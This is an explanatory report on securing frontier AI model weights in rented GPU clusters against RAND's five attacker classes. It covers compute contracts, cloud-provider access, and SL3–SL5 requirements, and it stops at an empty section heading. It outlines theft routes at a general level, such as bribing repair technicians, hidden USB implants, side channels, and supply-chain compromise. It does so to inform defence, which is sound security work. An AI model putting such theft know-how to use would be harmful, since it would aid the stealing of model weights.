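# Can frontier AI training on rented GPU clouds meet high model-weight security levels?

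## Model weights, rented GPU clusters and the five security levels

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train and run them on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). They rent much of that hardware, some of it from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A growing share comes from neoclouds, which are usually young cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPU clusters for AI.

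An AI company that rents from a neocloud puts its model weights, its most valuable file, on machines that another company owns, repairs and can physically access. How safe the weights are there depends on who is trying to steal them, since a lone hobbyist and a national intelligence agency call for very different defenses. The usual measure is a scale for model weights from RAND (2024), a nonprofit US research organization, with five security levels that each correspond to a class of attacker.

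### Weights and checkpoints

During training, software runs the model over large amounts of data and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The weights therefore hold the results of all the expensive parts of training, including the computing power, the data and the techniques engineers found along the way. A rival who wants equivalent weights without stealing them has to pay for all of this again. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a stolen copy is cheap by comparison, and RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The only other thing a thief needs is the architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. Many more people know the architecture than can reach the weights, and a thief might be able to work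 it out from the weights themselves.

In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, described two reasons for stealing a model. A country in a strategic race might gain years of progress. Nevo worried more about misuse, in which a thief runs a dangerous model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Such a model is hardly less useful to the thief when the developer has a better one a few months later, so older models can still need guarding.

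Weights are also large, which RAND treats as an advantage for the defender. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not several terabytes of weights, and sending that much data over a network takes time and leaves traces.

A training run produces many copies of the model's weights before the model is finished, because hardware breaks. *CoreWeave*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day. Only 47 of those interruptions were planned upgrades. Training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually the optimizer state (extra data that training needs to resume), so that a crash does not lose weeks of work.

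A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A training checkpoint is typically several times larger because it also includes the optimizer state, which in common training methods holds at least two more numbers for every weight. A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the optimizer state, and a checkpoint from late in training is nearly as useful to them as the finished model.

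### Who can touch what in a rented cluster

A rented cluster involves at least four parties. One is the landlord, which owns the building and supplies power and cooling. For example, a TeraWulf subsidiary will provide Anthropic with about 401 megawatts at a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, from late 2027 under a 20-year lease, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter based on company filings. A landlord's staff may never log in to a server, but they control doors, cable routes and electricity, and they or their contractors have ordinary reasons to be in the building.

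The provider installs the servers, runs the network and the storage, and sends technicians to swap failed parts. It keeps a good deal of power over the machines even when it rents them as bare metal, meaning whole physical servers without the provider's virtualization layer in between. CoreWeave, a leading neocloud, rents this way, and Nanos and colleagues describe two components that keep it in control:

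- Every server has a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board through which an operator can restart or reinstall the machine from outside its operating system. CoreWeave cuts the connection between the tenant's operating system and this controller and keeps the controllers on an isolated network. Very large customers can reach the controllers of their own machines through a gateway. Some other neoclouds simply hand customers direct access.
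- Every server also contains an Nvidia network processor that does the jobs a virtualization layer would otherwise do, such as encrypting traffic and keeping tenants apart. CoreWeave's team programs it.

So bare metal removes one layer of the provider's software from the machine and leaves the provider in charge of two computers inside it.

The hardware maker can affect a cluster's security without visiting the site, because it designs the chips and writes the firmware, the low-level code that starts them. A flaw or a planted change can arrive with a delivery or an update. The AI company controls the operating system it installs, the training code, its employees' accounts and, with the right arrangements, the encryption keys for stored data. Those keys protect the weights least while the model is running, because a GPU needs the weights in readable form to compute with them. Unless special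 hardware features shield the GPU's memory, whoever controls the machine may be able to read the weights.

Arrangements often involve more parties than this. Many neoclouds add capacity with GPUs that someone else owns; Nanos and colleagues name CoreWeave as one of the few that does not. The chips' owner may also be a purely financial entity. Cape Fear Advisors traced a financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteeing $29 billion. Lenders do not handle the machines, but a plan to open them and add security hardware may well need the owner's consent.

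Four hosting arrangements differ in how many of these people can get near the weights.

- In a *shared cluster*, several tenants (the provider's customers) use the same machines, network or storage.
- In a *dedicated cluster*, one tenant rents whole bare-metal machines in a building that others also use.
- In a *dedicated building*, the provider's staff run an entire site for one tenant.
- At a *lab-run site*, the AI company runs the machines and controls access, while the provider supplies the building and power.

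Going down the list, the arrangements remove other customers first from the lab's machines and then from the site. The provider's staff are present in all of them except the lab-run site, where the landlord's staff and the hardware maker are still involved. The categories are less distinct in practice. CoreWeave's customers get whole machines, for instance, but different customers' machines can sit on one internal network, which CoreWeave divides with a separate key for each tenant. By the definitions above, that is still a shared cluster, though a much better one than a cluster whose tenants share servers.

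### What AI companies rent today

OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave are the clearest example of frontier training on a neocloud. The two companies announced deals worth $11.9 billion in March 2025, $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September, totaling $22.4 billion. Nanos and colleagues describe the deals as "targeting training". This is an analyst's description, not a quoted contract term, but if it is right, the weights and all the checkpoints are created on CoreWeave's machines.

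Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is larger and harder to classify, because SpaceX also makes rockets and develops the Grok models, which is unusual for a neocloud. *SpaceX Becomes A "Neo Cloud" Landlord* (Scott, 2026) applied the term to SpaceX in June. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting out AI compute, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Under the original terms in SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. The total over the full term is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

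The contract has since grown. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's documents with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on October 26 for its own listing. In June the deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A tenant that may leave within months has little reason to pay for a hardened data center, and its landlord has little reason to build one without a committed customer.

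Evidence from the spring suggests that most of this capacity is not for training. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that it would go primarily to inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, while SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus II. This fits the history of Colossus 1, where SpaceX had run into mismatched chips and delays in linking the site to its other data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Such problems hurt a training run, in which many machines must work in sync, far more than a service that answers separate requests. But "primarily" leaves room for some training, and the statement is weak evidence about the added capacity because it predates the October terms, which set a monthly rate about two and a half times the original.

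Training and serving clusters both hold weights worth stealing, but a defense that works for one may be impractical for the other. A serving cluster holds complete, finished weights and, unlike a training cluster, doesn't constantly write checkpoints to storage. But it must answer requests from the internet at all hours, which RAND lists as a constraint on how far a company can isolate a model. A training cluster has less need to communicate with outside systems.

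The two Colossus sites also fall under different hosting arrangements. Anthropic took all the capacity at Colossus 1, which makes it a dedicated building if SpaceX's staff run it. Colossus II is at best a dedicated cluster, because SpaceX was training Grok 5 there, according to the prospectus passage Willison quoted. SpaceX is therefore both Anthropic's provider at that site and a competitor with an obvious use for a better model. No public evidence suggests that SpaceX has tried to look at Anthropic's weights. Hyperscalers raise a milder form of the same worry. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could learn about its business from supplying it.

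Hyperscalers still have the largest share of Anthropic's committed spending. Even if it leaves the capacity idle, Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The SpaceX maximum is almost the same as the Google minimum. Contracts with more typical neoclouds are less certain. In August, Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*) reported that Anthropic would rent capacity in West Virginia from Nscale for six years. By November, Patience noted, up to $44.6 billion of the deal depended on financing that Nscale had not found. Anthropic was also free to drop a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, another neocloud, which had missed a deadline for leasing its site.

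Anthropic is also moving toward sites that are nearly its own. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, Forlini reported, partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, describes the result as leased chips in dedicated facilities. Whether these become lab-run sites or just dedicated buildings depends on who decides who may enter the machine halls, which matters more for security than the financing does. Anthropic shows no sign of moving to outright ownership. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, compared the company's spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the leases it had signed that had yet to begin, and the leases were more than 600 times larger.

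### Five classes of attacker, five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and head start behind a single operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to withstand attacks in the class with the same number.

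| Level and attacker | RAND's name for the attack | Who RAND has in mind | People and time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 against OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; skilled hackers firing at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 against OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | Professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers |
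| SL3 against OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far less | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to sensitive resources |
| SL4 against OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people with mixed skills, including spying and physical entry, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
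| SL5 against OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states want most | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The same government can carry out the operations in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the top countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while they reserve OC5 operations for very few targets. The difference between SL4 and SL5 is therefore largely how much a capable state wants this particular model.

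RAND defines SL1 through SL4 by the class of attacker a system can "likely" thwart. That qualifier matters at SL4 because the attacker can try repeatedly. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system has a 95 percent chance of stopping any one OC4 operation and faces 20 independent operations over some years. The chance that it stops all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. A defense that looks strong against one operation can therefore be poor against a state that runs them routinely.

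SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the AI company's own research team. A cloud provider's technician works for a different company but also has modest means and unusual access. A claim that a rented cluster meets SL3 therefore has to cover the provider's staff, even though the AI company has no control over their hiring or firing.

A security level also applies to a system rather than a company. According to Forlini, Anthropic has built software that spreads its work over several clouds and kinds of chip. This is sensible for cost and supply, but if the same model runs in all those places, its weights are only as safe as the least protected copy.

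RAND gives each level a benchmark, which lists the measures its experts considered the minimum, but stresses that the lists are not a certification standard. A provider can therefore implement every measure and still fall short of the level if an attacker of that class would probably succeed. RAND also wrote the lists for AI companies to implement themselves. At SL1, renting helps because a small company gets decent protection simply by using a modern cloud. Higher levels include measures for guarding, hardware and network design, which the provider controls in most rented clusters.

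## How renting changes the attacks that RAND's experts judged feasible

RAND chose the measures for each security level by working backward from attacks. Its researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might get at model weights, in nine categories ranging from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found a documented case, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that are not public. The experts then judged how feasible each vector is for each of the five attacker classes. RAND did not design the exercise around rented clusters, but one can still ask who has to block each vector when someone else owns the machines.

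### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND's scores run from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), with each score covering a 20-point band. The experts gave first estimates, commented on provisional scores and then discussed them at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published figures are therefore RAND's reading of where opinion centered, not true averages.

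The target in these estimates is an average technology company with SL1 defenses. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. For a mixed class such as OC3, the score describes whichever member is best at that attack. Bribery's score of 4 for OC3, for example, means a 60 to 80 percent chance that the best-placed attacker in the class gets something useful from a bribe at an ordinary company. This is a much weaker claim than a 60 to 80 percent chance of stealing a frontier model.

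RAND used the scores to help sort its defensive measures into security levels. As a starting rule, a defense against an attack route belongs in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that route. If renting raises OC3's score on a route from 1 to 2, a defense that RAND listed under SL4 should therefore move down to SL3.

RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, meaning malicious code, stolen credentials and ways of breaking or avoiding access controls. They disagreed much more about physical entry, supply chains, spying through people, and unusual access to data such as wiretaps. They also agreed more about attacker classes OC1 to OC3 than about the two state-level classes. On attacks specific to AI systems, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large. They generally considered insiders a significant risk. These disagreements make a rented cluster harder to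 assess, because the provider matters most in the categories the experts disputed.

By RAND's count, eight routes are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5:

- planting a backdoor in a security product or protocol
- reconstructing a model's weights from its answers to queries
- side channels, which reveal secrets through a machine's power use, radio emissions or timing
- defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms
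- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- an armed break-in
- placing an agent in the organization as a job candidate
- gaining financial or legal leverage over the organization

The score table includes a ninth attack, military takeover, but it scores only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, which may be why RAND left it out of the count. On rented machines, the provider or its landlord is the first line of defense against four of the eight attacks (side channels, locks, hardware and armed break-ins). Attackers can also use placement and leverage against the provider as well as the AI company. An AI company moving from SL3 to SL4 in a rented cluster therefore depends on the provider or its landlord for much of the extra protection.

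### What renting does to each category

Whether renting makes an attack easier depends on what it is compared with, and the most useful comparison is the same cluster in a building that the AI company owns and staffs. RAND assumes a slightly different victim. Under its SL1 benchmark, a company keeps its weights mostly in the data centers of "standard cloud providers", and at SL2, using such a data center automatically satisfies the requirement for guards and restricted entry. The scores therefore already allow for some renting, but from a mature provider. RAND does not define "standard", but Amazon and Google clearly qualify, while a young neocloud that leases its data center space from a third party may not.

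The table gives one attack from each category, with RAND's scores. The last column is an inference from who controls what in a rented cluster, and RAND's experts did not rate it.

| Category | Example of a route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Effect of renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Finding and using a single unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | May narrow on bare metal |
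| Compromising credentials | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Barely changes |
| Undermining access control | Flaws in the access control software | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Widens slightly |
| Bypassing the main defenses | Extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Widens |
| AI-specific attacks | Extracting the model through queries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Barely changes |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Widens |
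| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Usually widens |
| Supply chain | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Widens |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Widens |

Renting most clearly changes attacks on extra copies of the weights. RAND has in mind forgotten checkpoints and copies that a researcher meant to delete. On rented machines, these can also end up in the provider's storage system, its backups and the failed drives its technicians remove. SL2 requires a company either to prevent stray copies or to search its network for them regularly, but a tenant cannot search the provider's drives. The same category covers secondary ways of logging in that get less attention than the main one. A server's management controller is one of these, and in a rented cluster the provider usually controls it.

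A cloud provider is also a vendor with access to information. RAND's examples of such vendors are code-hosting services, consultants who configure servers and firms that handle security alerts. A company that owns and repairs the machines can do far more than any of these, so the scores in the table are probably too low for it. Attackers can also get in through a provider's suppliers. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into the login company Okta through one of Okta's suppliers, and from there it could reach 366 companies. The landlord often handles cooling at a rented GPU site, and the attackers who took the financial data of 110 million customers from the retailer Target came in through a heating and cooling contractor.

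Renting also increases the number of people who could reach the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. That count would exclude a provider's technicians and administrators, who aren't authorized to see the weights, even though some of them could gain access. Experts also told RAND about employees with emergency "break glass" access, who can obtain encryption keys outside the normal controls for administrative or legal reasons. A provider is likely to have such employees too.

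Renting lets a state that wants to place an agent choose between a research post at the AI company and a technician's job at the provider, which is presumably easier to get. The state can also use leverage over either company. RAND describes an investor who promotes a collaboration that includes legitimate access, and a fast-growing neocloud has many investors and lenders.

How hard it is to get physical access depends on the provider. An experienced provider may guard its buildings better than an AI company running its first data center. But standards vary. RAND cites a Chicago data center where thieves overpowered the guard and stole servers in the fourth break-in there in two years. A careful attacker would work quietly through cleaning or maintenance staff, since anyone with access to the room could carry out the attack.

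The risk of wiretaps depends on who owns the fiber and switches that carry the cluster's traffic, and the risk of side-channel attacks depends on who the other tenants are. Many experts think the weights are too large to leak through a side channel, but an encryption key is small enough to leak. Researchers have extracted keys from outside a room by measuring electrical emanations with $3,000 worth of equipment, and others have shown information leaking between GPUs in one system and between applications that run side by side. If tenants share servers, an attacker can run code on the same server as the training job by becoming a customer.

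Other attacks work much the same way wherever the servers are. They include phishing the AI company's employees and querying a public model for clues to its weights, although a cluster used only for training answers no public queries. Renting also doesn't protect tenants from their own carelessness. According to Google figures that RAND cites, weak passwords account for nearly half of the security incidents on Google cloud customers' accounts. Renting does add the provider's login system as a target, and even hyperscalers' login systems can be breached. In the Storm-0558 attack, intruders obtained a Microsoft key and forged login tokens for accounts at dozens of organizations.

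Malicious code is the one area where renting bare metal may help, at least compared with an ordinary cloud. The tenant installs its own operating system and can leave out almost everything that a training job does not need. Bare metal also removes the provider's virtualization software, along with any flaws in it. If nobody else uses the GPUs, the tenant can worry less about bugs like LeftoverLocals, which let one program read data that another had left in GPU memory. RAND calls this kind of reduction in attack surface the key theme of SL3.

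But an AI company could strip down its software just as well on its own hardware, where it could also update the firmware itself. Each vendor affected by PixieFail, a set of flaws in widely used startup firmware, had to issue its own fix, and some had not done so when the flaws became public in January 2024. A tenant may have to wait for the vendor to issue a fix and then for the provider to install it. The suggested limit at SL2 for security updates on production systems, including firmware, is 21 days.

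### A bribed technician in four hosting arrangements

An attacker could bribe a provider's technician whose job is to replace failed parts. RAND's account of recruitment suggests that the attacker need not admit to working for a foreign government or wanting a model. They could pose as a dealer in used drives, or as a startup that pays people to try out a monitoring gadget. The gadget could be a USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control, which costs as little as $180. Encrypted disks do not fully solve the problem, because a planted device can wait for a legitimate user to log in. States have gone to far more trouble than this. RAND cites a report that the planners of the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program set up several front companies just to get one mechanic into the plant at Natanz.

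In a shared cluster, the technician has a routine reason to handle almost any machine. A removed drive may hold several tenants' data, and a planted device can give the attacker a foothold on the provider's internal network to search for the AI company's machines. The AI company has little control over what the technician does and may never learn that a drive was taken or a device planted. Its main protection is that the technician may not know which machines are running its jobs.

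A dedicated cluster keeps other customers' software off the machines, but it also confines the weights to particular racks, which makes them easier to find. The AI company can pay for a locked cage, and the provider can check every visit against a repair ticket, but a bribed technician will often have a genuine ticket. When training is interrupted as often as it was in Meta's Llama run, another repair visit attracts no attention.

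A tenant that rents a whole building can ask for rules that would be hard to impose among many customers, such as having two people present whenever anyone opens a server and having guards search everyone who leaves. But recruiting an insider becomes easier in one respect, because every technician there works on that tenant's machines. The provider also still hires, pays and dismisses the technicians. The two-person rule fails if both members of a pair take bribes.

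At a lab-run site, the provider's technician has no routine access to the machine hall. The attacker has to bribe one of the AI company's own technicians, whom the company can vet and monitor itself, or settle for someone with less access, such as the landlord's electrician. The electrician cannot plug anything into a server but can cause an outage. RAND describes attackers who disrupt a critical service in the hope that staff rushing to restore it will connect debugging equipment to a system that should stay isolated. If the company calls in an engineer from the hardware maker for repairs, the attacker could also try to recruit that engineer.

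The AI company would probably benefit most here from running the site itself, because only that arrangement, of the four, changes who employs the technician. A strict two-person rule in a dedicated building might come close at lower cost, as long as the company can check that the provider enforces it.

The technician is a security risk well before SL4. RAND's experts judged attacks through staff or physical access about as feasible for the best-placed criminals or insiders (OC3) as for a standard operation by an intelligence agency (OC4). In RAND's table, bribery and extortion each score 4 for both groups, and direct physical access scores 3 for both.

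### How much weight the scores can bear

Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points and may rest on the views of only a few people. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 staff of frontier AI companies, 12 security specialists from government and industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. It does not list people who run data centers as a separate group. Readers also cannot multiply the scores along a chain of attacks, because each score describes a single step and an attacker's success at one step may change the odds at the next. The scores are better for comparing attackers and routes than for estimating how likely a theft is.

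RAND's feasibility estimates probably overstate the danger to a frontier AI company in one way, since such a company should have better defenses than the SL1 victim in the estimates. RAND expects its other errors to understate the danger. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public record is a poor guide. States also reuse their tools, which makes the next attack much cheaper than the first. And RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state acting in secret. It warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organizations there, which matters when a provider's site is abroad.

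### What has changed since 2024

RAND has since extended the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on 20 experts and listed 44 routes of attack, six of them new. An insight may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, so a limit on outgoing data that would stop a thief from copying the weights would not stop one from copying a training recipe. A host could also learn some insights without reaching the weights, for example from training code on its storage, job logs or the network layout the AI company requests.

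The 2024 scores also predate today's AI tools, which might give weaker attackers abilities that only stronger ones had. RAND thought the nature of seven attack routes could change very rapidly: the five AI-specific ones, social engineering and password cracking. It suspected that targeted phishing would be among the first attacks to benefit from AI. But social engineering already scored 4 for OC2 and 5 for every class above it, so its scores have little room to rise.

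The scores for zero-days, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about, have far more room to rise. Finding and using a single zero-day scored 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. Access to many zero-days scored 1 for OC2, 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4. RAND considers the number of zero-days crucial, because monitoring software and a few layers of defense can work against an attacker with two but fail against one with 50. Finding flaws is largely programming work, at which AI has improved greatly since 2024, so these low scores are the most likely to be out of date. If AI tools raise OC2's score for access to many zero-days from 1 to 2, RAND's rule would move the defenses against that attack from SL3 to SL2.

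The 2026 study's ratings can be partly compared with those from 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that attacks through the software supply chain, such as a poisoned open-source package, scored highly for every class of attacker. In 2024, the corresponding route to model weights scored only 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2. Tampering with the hardware supply chain remained much harder for those two classes because it requires physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence.

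One would expect this pattern if AI were spreading software skills without changing physical access, but it is weak evidence of that. The experts rated attacks on insights rather than weights, the researchers converted their yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale, and the workshop took place in May 2025. The study attributes the high software scores to the openness of the open-source ecosystem and does not credit AI tools. It also reprints the 2024 definitions of the five attacker classes unchanged, so it is unclear whether a hobbyist with a capable AI agent still belongs in OC1.

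If AI mainly helps attackers with software, a weak attacker still cannot get past a guard, but may now find a flaw in the systems a provider uses to manage its machines. A tenant usually can't inspect or patch those systems, no matter how small it keeps its own software.

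## What written standards ask of a data center at SL3, SL4 and SL5

Many of the measures RAND lists concern the AI company's own accounts, staff and code, and these are the same whoever owns the servers. From SL3 up, RAND also specifies who may share, guard and enter the place where the weights are. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

### SL3: separate machines and a provider as secure as its tenant

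A cluster whose tenants share servers cannot meet SL3. RAND says the machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys should not also be used for less secure work, and it specifically excludes machines that other organizations use. It also says the cloud network should carry only sensitive data, and gives the example of GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work, rather than Amazon's standard service. GovCloud has many customers, so RAND apparently accepts a network that several careful tenants share.

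Every path from a public space to the machines must go through two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards must sweep the building for intruders about every hour and for planted devices about every month. RAND wants the AI company or a high-end security firm to handle physical security, rather than the building's owner. A neocloud that leases its space therefore couldn't leave security to its landlord. On a literal reading, a neocloud that owns its building would have to hand security over to an outside firm or the AI company.

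SL3 also changes how researchers work. Nobody may read the weights directly, even with authorization, because anyone who can read them can copy them. RAND suggests three substitutes:

- The security team approves narrow functions, such as one that takes in text and returns only the model's answer.
- Researchers run whatever code they like on a machine that lets out only a trickle of data.
- Researchers work freely in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would admit at most 50 people.

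RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals satisfy none of these. All three also depend on nobody being able to bypass the software, but a provider's administrator who can read a server's memory could bypass it.

This is partly why RAND extends SL3 to suppliers. Any company whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security comparable to the AI company's own. An AI company therefore can't claim SL3 on a neocloud that operates at SL2, however good its own security is. RAND's summary of SL3 includes air conditioners in the supply chain to monitor.

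SL3 calls for two independent layers of defense, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND counts a layer only if it would hold after every other layer had failed. In a rented cluster, a cautious tenant would count the provider's guards, network isolation and management controllers as one layer, because one company employs the people responsible for all three, and a state with leverage over that company might get past them all at once.

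RAND's 2024 list is a rough benchmark, and more formal texts are being prepared. The final agenda for an AI data center security workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, includes a RAND talk on an SL3 standard (NIST, 2026). An earlier agenda also includes a talk on a security framework from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards (NIST, 2026). Neither agenda's standards session includes a talk on SL4, and the 2024 list is still the main guide for that level.

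### SL4: a sealed room and hardware that outsiders have checked

At SL4 the weights may exist only inside what RAND calls a protected setup, which is physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined connections. It can be as small as one server or as large as a data center. A training run needs thousands of machines that all work on the weights, so the setup would have to enclose the whole cluster.

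RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot provide this, although "a more boutique service" might. Machines that handle the weights may not share a room with untrusted devices or stand near a thin wall with untrusted space behind it. The AI company's hardware therefore needs at least a separate room, not just a locked cage in a shared hall.

Staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the servers and fill unused USB ports with epoxy. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the servers. Guards and electronic systems together prevent any one or two people from reaching the servers without further approval, which is stricter than the usual two-person rule.

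RAND also stops trusting general-purpose hardware and ordinary software at the most critical points. Simple special-purpose chips that cannot run arbitrary code must handle all traffic in and out, and hardware must cap how fast data can leave. Confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's own operator during processing, must withstand physical attack, but the GPU versions RAND looked at in 2024 did not. RAND also requires a source code audit of all hardware, and it named GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap. In a CoreWeave server, the audit would have to cover both Nvidia's code in the network processor and whatever CoreWeave has added.

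The remaining SL4 measures are organizational. They include a security team of about 100 people, careful vetting of investors, and controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified federal data.

### SL5: isolation, and probably government help

SL5 adds armed guards, constant supervision of everyone near the machines, and inspections as often as weekly for drill holes and swapped cables. RAND allows the weights to be stored either on a network with no connection to the outside except for critical production uses, or in a sealed device that runs the model but physically can't output its weights. RAND knew of no working example of such a device, and it expects training to take place on the isolated network.

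Security also takes priority over keeping the system running, so staff are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find a fault, even when the cluster is down. Training hardware breaks often, so an SL5 site would need its own spare parts, test equipment and repair staff inside the perimeter.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that implementing its full list of measures would probably require help from the national security community. The measures suggest that agencies could help by naming hardware makers they trust, advising on tamperproof enclosures and explaining the full rules for the most sensitive classified information, whose level of protection SL5 is meant to match. RAND does not think the government has to accredit the site. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo later proposed a national effort to reach the level.

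The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about basics. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every class of attacker, in which case a good dedicated cluster might already be enough. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case even a cluster that meets every SL5 measure could lose its weights. The measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most were also the most controversial.

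### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit project that brings together AI companies, data center operators and former government security officials. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in March. They thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and the security chief of the neocloud Fluidstack, among others, but note that a mention doesn't imply endorsement. The group updated the text on June 4 but kept the version number at 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*).

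The draft is an overlay, a list of changes to an existing catalog of security controls, in this case NIST's SP 800-53. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, recommends overlays as the main route to standards in this field. It also recommends the strictest class of protection for the management network, through which a provider controls its servers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, proposes starting with current best practice and working up to defenses against states. The Task Force instead started with the hardest level, and within it the measures that take longest to prepare, so its draft is deliberately incomplete. Later versions will build on the rules for Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's cloud category for information classified up to Secret.

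#### The network

The AI company's most sensitive work takes place on an SL5 network with no connection to any outside network. That network may link several data centers and offices. Within it are weight enclaves, isolated subnetworks that hold the weights and only the systems that must read them, such as those for training. The rules for an enclave are strict:

- It has to fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave.
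- It runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and nobody may write code interactively inside it.
- An outbound bandwidth limit, a hardware cap on how fast data can leave, protects the weights if other defenses fail.

Researchers can still try things quickly in confined environments on the wider SL5 network. Thiergart and colleagues design for a company whose best models do AI research internally, including writing and running experiments. Their design does not accommodate a public service. That suits a training cluster, but a company that later sells access to the same model will need a second copy somewhere less protected.

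#### The building

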